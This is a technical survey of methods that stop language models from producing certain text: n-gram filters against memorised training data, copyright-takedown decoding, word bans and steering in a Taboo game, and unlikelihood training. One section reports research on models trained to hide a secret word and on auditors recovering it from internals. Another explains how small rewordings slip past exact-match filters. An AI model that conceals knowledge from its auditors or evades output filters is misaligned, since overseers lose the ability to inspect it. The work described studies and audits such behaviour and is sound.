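Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes reproduce them word for word, including personal details and copyrighted text. Changes to training only partly solve this problem. Removing duplicate documents makes memorisation rarer but doesn't rule it out. Differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, produces worse models. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) therefore built an output filter called MemFree decoding, which stops a model from writing any sequence of ten tokens that occurs often in its training data. They built it largely to show that a filter can block exact copies almost perfectly and still let inexact copies through.

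### How the filter works

Discarding finished texts that match the training data works badly. A model that gives a memorised passage very high probability will write it again on every attempt, so the user gets nothing. A text that begins with copied material and then departs from it doesn't match as a whole, so it isn't discarded.

MemFree instead checks every n-gram while the model is writing. With greedy search, it works as follows:

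1. The program takes the most probable next token and joins it to the nine tokens before it, which may include part of the prompt.
2. It looks up this 10-gram in a store of n-grams from the training data.
3. If the 10-gram is there, the program masks the token and tries the next most probable one.
4. It adds the first token that passes to the text.

The program needs to check only the 10-gram that ends in the new token, because it has already checked the earlier ones. If the model samples its tokens, the program applies the mask before top-k sampling cuts the list and renormalises the probabilities.

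The n-gram length is a compromise, because short n-grams block ordinary phrases and long ones let through distinctive passages slightly shorter than the n-gram length. Ippolito and colleagues considered ten tokens a cautious choice, although it prevents the model from writing "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

### The Bloom filter and its mistakes

Their models had learned from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, which is too large to search at every step. The program therefore stores the n-grams in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, it applies several hash functions, each of which converts the n-gram into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks the bits at the same positions. If any of them is 0, the n-gram was never added, so the filter never misses a stored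 n-gram. If all of them are 1, the n-gram was probably added, but other n-grams may have set those bits, so the filter sometimes reports a false match.

For N n-grams and a false positive rate f, the filter needs this many bits:

m = −N · ln(f) / (ln 2)²

Ippolito and colleagues chose a 1% false-positive rate, which requires about 9.6 bits per n-gram and seven hash functions. They stored only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models mostly memorise repeated text. This shrank the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion n-grams. Ten thousand look-ups took 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

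At a 1% rate, the program wrongly rejects about one harmless token in a hundred. If these errors are independent, about 40% of 50-token texts contain at least one. This usually does little harm because the model has another good candidate, but a name or a number may have no acceptable substitute. Generating the text again doesn't help, since the same n-gram always leads to the same bits.

The filter also blocks legitimate phrases that are common in the training data. Ippolito and colleagues searched the reference answers of standard language tests for blocked 10-grams. In summaries of US bills, 3.0% of the 10-grams were in the filter, three times what false positives alone would produce. At least one blocked 10-gram appeared in 88.6% of the summaries. Many came from titles of laws, such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". In a set of Russian texts, the filter contained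 42.9% of the 10-grams. The models' vocabulary was built for English and splits Russian words into many pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. These figures are a worst case, because they assume the model would otherwise give the reference answer exactly. An operator can leave laws or Wikipedia out of the filter.

### What still got through

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, in sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage from the Pile and had it write the next 50 with greedy search. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and 4 with it. Those 4 occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they weren't in the filter.

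To measure approximate copying, they compared each output with the true continuation using BLEU, scored here from 0 to 1, and counted a score above 0.75 as a copy. Without MemFree, this test found up to twice as many copies as exact matching did. With MemFree, the average BLEU score was about 0.6 for models of every size. The filter reduced similarity, especially for passages that occurred many times in the training data, but 0.6 is still a large overlap. Some of this overlap is harmless. In a random sample of outputs that scored above 0.9, most were repetitive text or lists of numbers, and a model can continue a list from 293 to 312 without having memorised it.

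The filter leaves so much because one changed token is enough to break a match. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The keeper lit the lamp at nine and rowed home before the storm", each word is one token, and the filter blocks sequences of five. The model writes "The keeper lit the", and the program rejects "lamp", so the model writes "lantern". No sequence that includes "lantern" matches, so the model can continue with "at nine and rowed" before the program rejects "home". The model writes "back" and finishes the sentence:

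> The keeper lit the lantern at nine and rowed back before the storm.

Eleven of the thirteen words are the same, and so is the information. When the filter blocks copied 10-grams, a model can still copy nine of every ten tokens. Most of the 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes, which included "Wildife" for "Wildlife", "claims" for "claim" and "quarter" for "Quarter". Most of the preceding text still matches the memorised passage, so the model often returns to it after the changed token.

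Asking for different formatting or style also defeats the filter, because the model changes the memorised text so that it no longer matches. Ippolito and colleagues found this weakness in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an optional filter that hides suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. They sent their paper to researchers at GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it.

### Whether exact matching is the right test

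Ippolito and colleagues conclude that exact matching is too narrow a definition of memorisation, and that blocking exact copies is "necessary but not sufficient" to prevent leaks of training data. They would also count outputs that are very similar in wording or meaning as memorised, but admit such similarity is hard to define. Their BLEU threshold may count too many texts as memorised, or too few. What counts as a copy also differs between English prose and computer code, and a looser definition makes it harder to separate memorised text from knowledge of facts.

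Newer measurements support the claim that exact matching misses a lot of memorised text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability that a model continues a training passage correctly, and count the passage as extractable if this is at least one in a thousand. For the open model OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word. Also accepting continuations with a few changed tokens raised the figure to at least 2.57%. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% probability of writing the exact continuation, and a 36% probability of writing either that or one of two close variants. One of the variants was the model's most likely continuation, so an exact test with greedy search would have recorded no memorisation.

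Ippolito and colleagues accept that exact matching still has a narrower use. It detects indisputable copying with little computation, and a filter based on it limits the length of literal quotations. It protects privacy only weakly, because a model can still leak a phone number by adding a space to it. It is better suited to copyright, since US law protects the wording of a text and not the facts in it, so a filter that changed the wording but kept the facts would work well for that purpose.

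MemFree sometimes preserves a text's wording but damages its facts. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model continue a news report about a storm while the filter blocked the report's text. Much of the report survived, with misspellings such as "huricanes" and "disipated", but "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" became "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season". In another report, the longest word-for-word match fell from 139 words to 4, while the score for similarity in meaning fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. This second output is closer to what copyright law requires, although it contained some garbled figures, such as "1 00,00 births".

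### Copying and usefulness in later tests

The storm report comes from CoTaEval, a test that Wei and colleagues designed to measure both copying and usefulness. They measured copying with eight similarity scores and combined them into a win rate, the chance that a method's output beats that of another randomly chosen method. Win rates depend on which methods are compared, so they are comparable only within one experiment. To measure usefulness, the researchers asked the model questions about facts in the protected articles and scored the answers out of 100.

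When the prompt contained the article, MemFree raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 25.4% to 45.7% but lowered its answer score from 53.9 to 47.3. Instructing the model not to violate copyright worked better, with a win rate of 59.1% and no loss in the answer score. On the 70-billion-parameter version, MemFree did better, with a win rate of 62.8% compared with 28.4% for the instruction. These runs used 6-grams. In a separate comparison, using 12-grams kept the answer score at 53.5 but lowered MemFree's win rate from 63.0% to 48.4%.

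MemFree did much worse when the model had memorised the articles during further training. Its win rate was 24.8%, compared with 19.6% with no protection and 54.1% with the instruction. A form of unlearning, which trains the model to forget particular texts, had the highest win rate, 66.2%, but it lowered the answer score from 40.5 to 28.3. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) leaves unlearning out of its own comparison partly because of such losses.

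Wei and colleagues also tested Reversed Context-Aware Decoding, or R-CAD. It retrieves the protected passage c that best fits the prompt x and computes the logits twice, with and without the passage:

z_new = (1 + α) · z(x) − α · z(c, x)

With α = 1, a token whose logit rises from 5 to 9 when the model sees the passage ends up at 2 × 5 − 9 = 1. A token that stays at 4 is unaffected. R-CAD reached a win rate of 41.7% but almost halved the speed. The answer score didn't change, because the program normally switches R-CAD on only when it finds a close match. When the program retrieved the right article every time, the score fell to 5.7, because the subtraction penalises everything the passage makes more likely, including the facts.

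More recent methods compare two models and don't need a list of protected texts. TokenSwap, from *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), uses a small model alongside the large one, since small models memorise less. For a chosen set of common words, it replaces the large model's probabilities with the small model's, rescaled to the same total. If the large model gives "the" 0.6 and "a" 0.1, and the small one gives them 0.2 and 0.15, TokenSwap doubles the small model's values to 0.4 and 0.3. All other words keep the large model's probabilities.

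He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine a "risky" model with a "safe" one that has learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text. The new distribution is a weighted geometric mean, where w is the safe model's weight:

p_new ∝ p_safe^w · p_risky^(1−w)

Suppose only two words are possible. The risky model gives the memorised word a probability of 0.98, and the safe model gives it 0.1. With w = 0.5 the word gets 0.70, and with w = 0.8 it gets 0.27. At each step, the program chooses w so that the result stays within a set distance of the safe model. Unused distance carries over to later steps. A prompt that the risky model seems to have memorised starts with a deficit, because most copying happens early. This guarantees a limit on the average divergence from the safe model over the whole text. Copying is still possible if the limit is generous, because the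 method doesn't forbid any particular passage.

He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They scored each method's reduction in copying on a scale where the risky model is 0% and the safe model is 100%, and checked which methods reached 75%. The quality scores below are for one pair, with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model. Factuality is the share of supported claims in generated biographies, and a language model judged fluency.

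| Method | Pairs reaching 75% | Factuality | Fluency (out of 5) | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree | 1 of 6 | 0.37 | 3.18 | 1.0× |
| R-CAD | 4 of 6 | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0× |
| TokenSwap | 5 of 6 | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3× |
| Anchored Decoding | 6 of 6 | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1× |

Instructing the model not to copy never reached 75%. The safe model alone scored only 0.09 on factuality, so Anchored Decoding gains a lot from the risky model.

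The winning method's inventors ran the comparison, and its design puts MemFree at a disadvantage. Four of the six copying measures count near-copies, which MemFree doesn't try to stop. MemFree's blocklist also contained only the passage that a search program ranked most relevant, whereas Ippolito and colleagues' filter covered the frequent 10-grams of the whole training set. But an operator without the training data would face the same limitation. Anchored Decoding avoids it, but requires a suitable safe model and access to the logits of both models.

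## Word bans in the game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the words listed on a card, and the others try to guess it. The player has to find different words, whereas a filter against copying has failed if a memorised passage comes back slightly reworded. The game therefore tests both whether a model avoids the banned words and how much of the meaning still reaches a reader.

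In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two language models write clues for 194 Italian Taboo cards. One was gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. The other was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that can reason at length before it answers. The researchers ran it with and without this reasoning. A clue broke the rules if it contained a forbidden word, another word with the same stem, or the target word itself.

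### Four ways to forbid a word

The simplest method is a prompt that lists the forbidden words and instructs the model to avoid them and any word with the same root, and to use at most 30 words. It doesn't instruct the model to avoid the target word.

The mask takes effect before the model writes anything. A program reduces each forbidden word to its stem, the part that stays the same when the ending changes. It then bans every token that begins with the stem, and every shorter token that the stem begins with. If a card forbade "pesce" (fish), the stem would be "pesc". The mask would remove "pescatore" (fisherman), as intended, but also "pesca" (peach) and the short token "pe", which can start many other words. On average, the mask banned 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. It banned 2,171 for the card "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, because that card forbade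 the phrase "per la miseria". The program treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden stems, which removed unrelated words such as "larghezza" (width).

Backtracking works much as in the Antislop sampler, except that it matches stems. When the model completes a word with a forbidden stem, the program returns to the word's first token and bans that token at that position only. Candussio and colleagues report that this method leaves "per" and "la" available on the "accipicchia" card.

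Steering changes the hidden state using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a topic. To find the feature for a forbidden word, the researchers gave gemma-3-4b-it the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by the word. They chose the feature that responded most strongly to it, out of about 65,000.

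While the model writes a clue, a program averages the vectors of the card's features to get d, and moves the hidden state h at layer 29 of 34 away from it:

h_new = h + α · ‖h‖ · d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α is the control strength, which is negative when the program steers away from the features. Suppose h has length 100, α is −0.2, and a card has five features whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The program subtracts 20 times their average, so the state moves by only 4 along each feature. The push against each forbidden word therefore gets weaker as the number of forbidden words on a card increases.

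The steered model doesn't receive the list of forbidden words. Steering, like a mask, leaves the model's weights unchanged, but its effect passes through the remaining layers and can change the logit of every token.

### How often the models obeyed

The table shows the share of clues that kept to the rules. Candussio and colleagues tested steering only on gemma-3-4b-it.

| Method | gemma-3-4b-it | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
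|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Mask | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | – | – |

Steering did better than no constraint but much worse than the other methods. Of the steered clues, 31.4% contained a forbidden word and another 11.9% contained a related form. That leaves 56.7%, which the paper also reports. The table's figure is 55.7% because it also excludes the 1% of clues that named the target. One likely reason for the weak result is that a feature can represent a concept clearly and still have little influence on what the model writes, as Candussio and colleagues point out.

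With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b complied more often under the prompt than under either ban, because neither ban covered the target word. Under the mask, the model failed on 15 cards and named the target on all 15. Under backtracking, it failed on 25 and named the target on 24. With the prompt, it named the target on only four. If the target had been on the list, the mask would have prevented all of its failures, and prompting would have lost its lead.

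A ban may make such leaks more common. When it removes the most natural words, renormalisation raises the probability of all the others, including the target, which is already a likely word in a sentence about itself. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b named the target in 4.1% of clues with no constraint, 7.7% under the mask and 12.4% under backtracking. Without reasoning, the share rose from 12.9% to 17.5% under both bans. The prompt lowered the share with and without reasoning, perhaps because a list of forbidden words makes it obvious that the task is a guessing game.

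Compliance with the prompt was 72.2% without reasoning and 97.4% with it, but a repetition penalty may explain some of the difference. Only the reasoning runs used this penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If it also applied to the prompt, it made the forbidden words listed there less likely.

### How much meaning got through

To find out whether the clues worked, Candussio and colleagues gave each one to a judge model and asked it for the word. They then checked whether the target's first token was among the ten tokens the judge considered most likely. Both models served as judges. These are the results for the clues by gemma-3-4b-it:

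| Method | Judge: gemma-3-4b-it | Judge: gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompt | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Mask | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steering | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Both judges did best with the unrestricted clues and worst with the prompted ones. The mask removed every forbidden word, yet its clues passed about 70% as often as unrestricted clues with one judge and about 83% as often with the other. This is a good result in Taboo, but it would be a bad one for an operator who bans words to suppress a topic, because most of what made the topic recognisable survived the ban. The mask's excess bans had little measurable effect, since backtracking scored about the same.

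Candussio and colleagues suggest that a ban pushes the model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while a model given only an instruction becomes too cautious and gives little information. They also argue that steering keeps the associations around a concept, which would explain its 21.1%. A simpler explanation is that 43% of the steered clues contained a forbidden word or a related form, and forbidden words make good clues. The unrestricted clues, which broke the rules most often, also scored highest. A fairer test would compare only the clues that obeyed the rules. The other judge also gave a different result for steering, ranking it below both bans.

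Both judges guessed poorly. For clues by gemma-3-4b-it, the target's first token was never the judge's first choice under any method. This may partly reflect the measure, because a model answering in Italian may well begin with an article or a formatting mark. Human guessers identified the target from 95% of other people's spontaneous clues, but gemma-3-4b-it ranked it in its top ten for only 10.3% of those clues, and gpt-oss-20b for none.

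The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. With gemma-3-4b-it as judge, prompted clues came last by the top-ten test but first by the average probability of the target. That average was only 0.07%, and nearly all of it came from a single card, where the target's probability was 12.7%. The top-ten test is less sensitive to outliers, but the differences on it were small. Backtracking beat prompting by 11 cards out of 194, and steering beat backtracking by 8.

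Eight people also guessed targets from the models' clues. They were right in 24 of 63 guesses (38.1%) for clues written under the bans, 9 of 29 (31.0%) for steered clues and 15 of 64 (23.4%) for prompted clues. If the bans and the prompt produced equally good clues, a gap as large as the one between them would still appear about 7% of the time. The groups also differ in their mix of models, and all the steered clues came from gemma-3-4b-it. The human results weakly support the judges' view that prompted clues are the least informative, and they provide almost no evidence about how steering ranks against the other two methods.

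The gap between models and people is much clearer. People guessed the target from 31% of the models' clues, compared with 85% of the clues that other people had written after some thought. They did even better with spontaneous clues, given without preparation, perhaps because the speaker could adjust them along the way. However, 17.9% of the spontaneous clues contained a forbidden word or a related form, compared with 2.5% of the prepared ones.

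Some model clues had nothing to do with the target. For "semolino" (semolina), the steered model described a hard bump on the skin, and the same model under a ban described a salty drop of liquid, such as a tear. Other clues were related to the target but described the wrong kind of thing, such as woodworking for "falegname" (carpenter). The researchers flagged 25 of the 160 clues in the human test as inappropriate.

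Steered clues also switched to English, French or Spanish in 44.8% of cases, compared with 6.4% under the bans, while prompted clues stayed in Italian. GPT-4o mini similarly switched to the Russian "онлайн" when the word "online" was banned. The switching may also inflate the compliance figure, because the program checks for Italian stems and could miss a forbidden word in translation. In this experiment, changing the hidden state was less reliable than changing the output and did more damage to the text. But Candussio and colleagues steered one small model at one layer, with one feature per word, so better-chosen features might work much better.

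### Whether the word is still inside the model

These results concern only the models' output. A model that avoids a word may still represent it internally, depending on what keeps it from saying the word.

Masking a word at the output doesn't change the model's hidden state for a given text, so any trace of the word there remains. This follows from how masking works, but it doesn't show whether the model represented the word at all.

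A prompt, by contrast, acts through the model's own computation. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, and told it not to use that answer. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. Avoiding a word is easier in Taboo, because a clue doesn't need any particular word.

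Rana then used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's last step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which tokens would be most probable if the model stopped there. For words with a high original probability, the forbidden word emerged only in the last six of 28 layers, whether or not the instruction worked. When it worked, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 on average, but when it failed, the probability kept rising, to 0.86.

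The avoided word can also still affect the text. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), instructions to avoid a concept eliminated all explicit mentions of it, but the resulting texts were still closer in meaning to the concept than texts from unrelated prompts. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Models trained to keep a word secret

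Much of the evidence on hidden words comes from models that researchers trained to withhold them. Unlike a mask, this training changes the weights and teaches the model both to use the word and to avoid saying it.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B learned to give hints about one secret word. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 while the model wrote a hint, averaged each token's probability over the whole text, and ignored the tokens the model had written. For 35% of the models, the top candidate was the secret word in at least one of ten hints. Accepting any of the top five candidates raised the share to 75%. With a sparse autoencoder instead of the logit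 lens, the corresponding shares were 35% and 55%.

Researchers could often read the word from a model's internals, but another language model guessed it more reliably from the hints alone, succeeding for 95% of the models. Good hints already prove that a model has information about its word, just as a good clue proves that a Taboo player knows theirs.

The same group ran a more careful test later that year in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). They trained three models, with the secret words "gold", "moon" and "flag" respectively. A smaller model then read a single response and guessed the word once. It was right 42.1% of the time from hints alone and 84.0% of the time when it also saw the logit lens's most likely tokens. Tokens from a sparse autoencoder helped equally. As a control, the researchers gave it logit-lens tokens from the original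 Gemma model, which had no secret word. These lowered the success rate to 19.4%, so the useful information came from the training.

The result was very different when the researchers asked directly for the word, which the model usually refused to reveal. The guesser succeeded 1.1% of the time without information from inside the model and 4.1% with the logit lens. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using the secret word, so the word is often missing from the hidden states during a refusal even though the model has learned it.

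They also warn that secrets can be unrealistically easy to extract from such models. In an earlier draft, they trained the models only on conversations about the secret, which biased the hidden states towards the word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation. Their training also suppressed the English word in particular, and methods that get a model to complete a sentence revealing its secret worked better when used to elicit the word in another language.

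*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for the secret word in another way. It examines 21 such Gemma models at the fixed markers that open each of the model's turns, before the model has written anything. The method groups similar hidden states into regions and looks for regions that appear only after training. For 17 models, the secret word was among the four tokens closest to the centre of such a region, and for 12 it was the closest.

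Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used a "reader", a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden states. When the other model gave cooperative hints, the reader named the exact word 93% of the time. They then trained readers on models with secret words, expecting them to become specialists. For one group of models, the general reader found the word 94% of the time, averaged over several kinds of prompt, but a reader trained on a model with the same secret found it only 35% of the time. The word was still detectable inside the specialist reader, which had learned not to report it. A reader may therefore fail to find a word that is present.

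Training can also leave a trace in a model's output scores (logits), which anyone with access to them can find without looking at hidden states. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a trained model and its original version on the same ordinary web texts. At each position, they subtract the original model's logits from the trained model's and record the tokens with the largest increases, 100 by default. They then count how often each token appears among them.

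For a model that hides the word "smile", "selfies" and "photographers" were each on the list at 51.8% of positions, and "photos" at 32.7%. "Smile" was not among the 20 most frequent tokens. Kocher and colleagues say the training actively suppresses the secret word, so related words stand out instead. An auditor who didn't know the secret word might guess "camera" from this list, but could still narrow the search to related words. A mask doesn't change the weights, so it produces no such pattern in the model's own logits.

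## Unlikelihood training against repetition and contradiction

A model that always picks its most probable next token often gets stuck in a loop. Welleck and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and asked it to continue a sentence about the languages in a song. It soon repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. Across many of the model's continuations, 44.2% of the 4-grams repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.6% in human text.

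Banning repeated 4-grams during decoding stops these loops, but it also removes repetition that people use naturally. Welleck and colleagues argue that the ordinary training loss is mainly at fault, because it produces a model that gives repeats too much probability. They therefore changed the loss, which changes the model's weights.

### The loss and its negative candidates

At position t, the token-level loss is:

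L_t = −log p(x_t) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c))

The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss for the correct token x_t. The second adds up the penalties on the negative candidates c, weighted by α.

The negative candidates are all the tokens that have already appeared in the training text, except the correct next one. When the model is predicting "wooden" in "The film was terrible and the acting was wooden", the candidates are the eight words before it. A program can extract them from the text, so no manual labeling is needed.

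This choice is crude, since people often repeat words. In the Wikipedia articles, 49% of words had already appeared among the previous 128, while the model predicted such a word 62% of the time. A word like "the" is on the list at nearly every position where it isn't the correct answer. The penalty therefore also discourages common words in general, which Welleck and colleagues consider useful because language models overuse them.

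The token-level penalty has another weakness. It acts only on text that people wrote, and the loops appear when the model continues its own text. The sequence-level version deals with this as follows:

1. The program takes 50 tokens of a training text and has the model write the next 100 with greedy search.
2. It marks every token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated n-gram.
3. It applies the penalty −log(1 − p) to each marked token.

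Updates on the model's own text contain only penalties, because that text has no correct next token. Half of the updates in this stage therefore use the loss from the earlier training. The stage took 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the main training.

### Which tokens the gradient raises

The gradient of the loss shows how training would change each logit. For a single negative candidate with probability p_neg, the push on its logit is −(1 + α) · p_neg. The push on any other token i is:

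y_i − p_i · (1 − α · p_neg / (1 − p_neg))

Here y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The likelihood term pushes every token down by its own probability and also pushes the correct token up by 1. The penalty pushes the negative candidate down by α · p_neg and raises the other tokens by the same total, split in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose α is 1, "terrible" is the only negative candidate that matters in the film sentence, and only four words can come next. The table shows the pushes when the probability of "terrible" is 0.6 and when it is 0.2.

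| Token | Probability | Push | Probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible (negative candidate) | 0.6 | −1.20 | 0.2 | −0.40 |
| wooden (correct) | 0.1 | +1.05 | 0.2 | +0.85 |
| awful | 0.2 | +0.10 | 0.4 | −0.30 |
| fine | 0.1 | +0.05 | 0.2 | −0.15 |

When "terrible" has a probability of 0.6, training pushes every other word up. At 0.2, it pushes down every word except "wooden", because the likelihood term outweighs the penalty's upward push. The switch happens at a probability of 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 when α = 1.

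The loss specifically promotes only one replacement, the word that came next in the training text. Among the other words, the penalty raises the score of "awful" twice as much as that of "fine" because "awful" was twice as probable. In a sequence-level update, where no word is correct, the penalty gives the largest increases to words the model already gave a high probability.

### Less repetition on Wikipedia text

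Welleck and colleagues tested four versions of their model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. The results below come from the September 2019 version of their paper, which predates the 2020 conference version.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy search | Repeated 4-grams, beam search | Distinct tokens, greedy search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
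| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 52.3% | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

Together, the two penalties removed 87% of the repetition under greedy search and nearly 98% under beam search, but raised perplexity by about 4%. The token-level penalty seems responsible for the increase, since the sequence-level penalty alone lowered perplexity slightly. This is probably because the token-level penalty also discourages words that people do repeat, while the sequence-level penalty discourages only whole repeated phrases. The sequence-level penalty also works on a model trained by someone else. With GPT-2, it reduced the share of repeated 4-grams from 50.6% to 4.2%.

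Some repetition remained, in a looser form. In a basketball player's biography, the original model wrote sentence after sentence saying that he "was named" to a team on a given date. The model trained with both penalties also wrote two such sentences in a row, but with different dates and honours.

Crowdworkers then compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons. They preferred the model with only the token-level penalty to the original in 57%, a preference that could be due to chance.

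A harder test compares the retrained model with the original model using other decoding methods. Crowdworkers preferred the retrained model to nucleus sampling in 59% of cases and to a ban on repeated 4-grams in 60%, but neither result was statistically significant. Language researchers, who didn't know which model had written which text, preferred it in 83% and 74% of cases, and both results were significant. The claim that retraining beats a ban therefore depends on a limited number of judgments by specialists.

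### Contradictions in dialogue

A program can find repeated phrases without labelled examples, but it needs them to learn what counts as a contradiction. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) takes its examples from Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs from conversations between people playing short written personas. Crowdworkers reduced each sentence to a triple of two terms and the relation between them. Comparing the triples shows whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral.

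Li and colleagues applied the ordinary loss to entailed and neutral sentences and the penalty to contradicting ones. Every token of a contradicting sentence, including harmless words, is a negative candidate at its position. If a speaker has said they dislike running, the penalty on "I love running" also falls on "I". The ordinary loss counteracts this, because many acceptable sentences also start with "I".

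The test gives the model one sentence and compares the perplexity of an acceptable second sentence with that of one that contradicts the first. The last two columns show how often the acceptable sentence had the lower perplexity.

| Second sentence | Perplexity, ordinary loss | Perplexity, with penalty | Beats contradiction, ordinary loss | Beats contradiction, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
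| Entailed | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Entailed, matched only by triple | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradicting | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

Before the penalty, the model usually found a contradiction more likely than a neutral remark. Li and colleagues think this is because contradictions share many words with the sentence they contradict. After the penalty, the perplexity of contradictions rose to 248.9, which means a typical token in one had a probability of about 0.4%, down from 8%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

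Unlike a word ban, unlikelihood training also made the same words likely or unlikely depending on what came before. When the speaker had said "I do not like running though", the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 and that of "I despise running" fell from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker had said the opposite, the perplexity of "I love running" fell to 3.1 and that of "I despise running" rose to 247.1.

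With full conversations, the effect was smaller. The model ranked neutral sentences above contradictions 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%, and the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. One example also shows a weakness with numbers. When a speaker had spent 12 years in real estate, a sentence that changed this to fifteen had a perplexity of 17.6 after training, low compared with the figures in the example about running.

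In all these tests, the model ranks ready-made sentences from the same kind of data as the training examples. The tests don't measure how often the model contradicts itself when it writes its own replies, which is what a user would notice.

### Copying, repetition and common words

Li and colleagues also used the penalty against other habits of dialogue models, and some of these experiments measured what replaced the penalised text. In one task, the model answers with the help of a supplied encyclopedia passage. Without a penalty, the model copied 44.1% of its n-grams from the passage and the conversation, compared with 16.0% for people. A penalty on copying reduced this to 22.9%, but repetition within a reply rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. When the model used beam search, a penalty on repetition almost eliminated repetition, but copying rose from 58.2% to 64.5%.

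Another experiment penalised words that the model used more often than people do. Each word's penalty had the weight p_model · log(p_model / p_human), so words that the model used no more often than people were exempt. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four classes by how often people use the words:

| Word class | People | Ordinary loss | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 40.0% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
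| Medium | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.9% |
| Rare | 20.0% | 15.7% | 18.8% |
| Rarest | 10.0% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

The penalty brought frequent words down to the human level. Most of the share they lost went to the medium class, which ended up above the human level, while the rarest words gained only half a percentage point. As in the film example, the probability went mainly to the next most likely words. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4, although milder settings raised it less.

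Later researchers tried to aim the penalty better. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, also worked on models that copy supplied facts. Replies by BART-large, a 2019 model, shared a sequence of 16 tokens with the supplied text 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.5% for people. Penalising every word of the supplied text would stop a model from using the facts at all. At each step, Yang and colleagues therefore penalise only the supplied token that the model considers most likely, and multiply the penalty by a weight β:

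β = cos((1 − p)π) + 1

The weight rises with the token's probability p, from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5 and 2 at p = 1, so it is largest for tokens that the model is about to copy.

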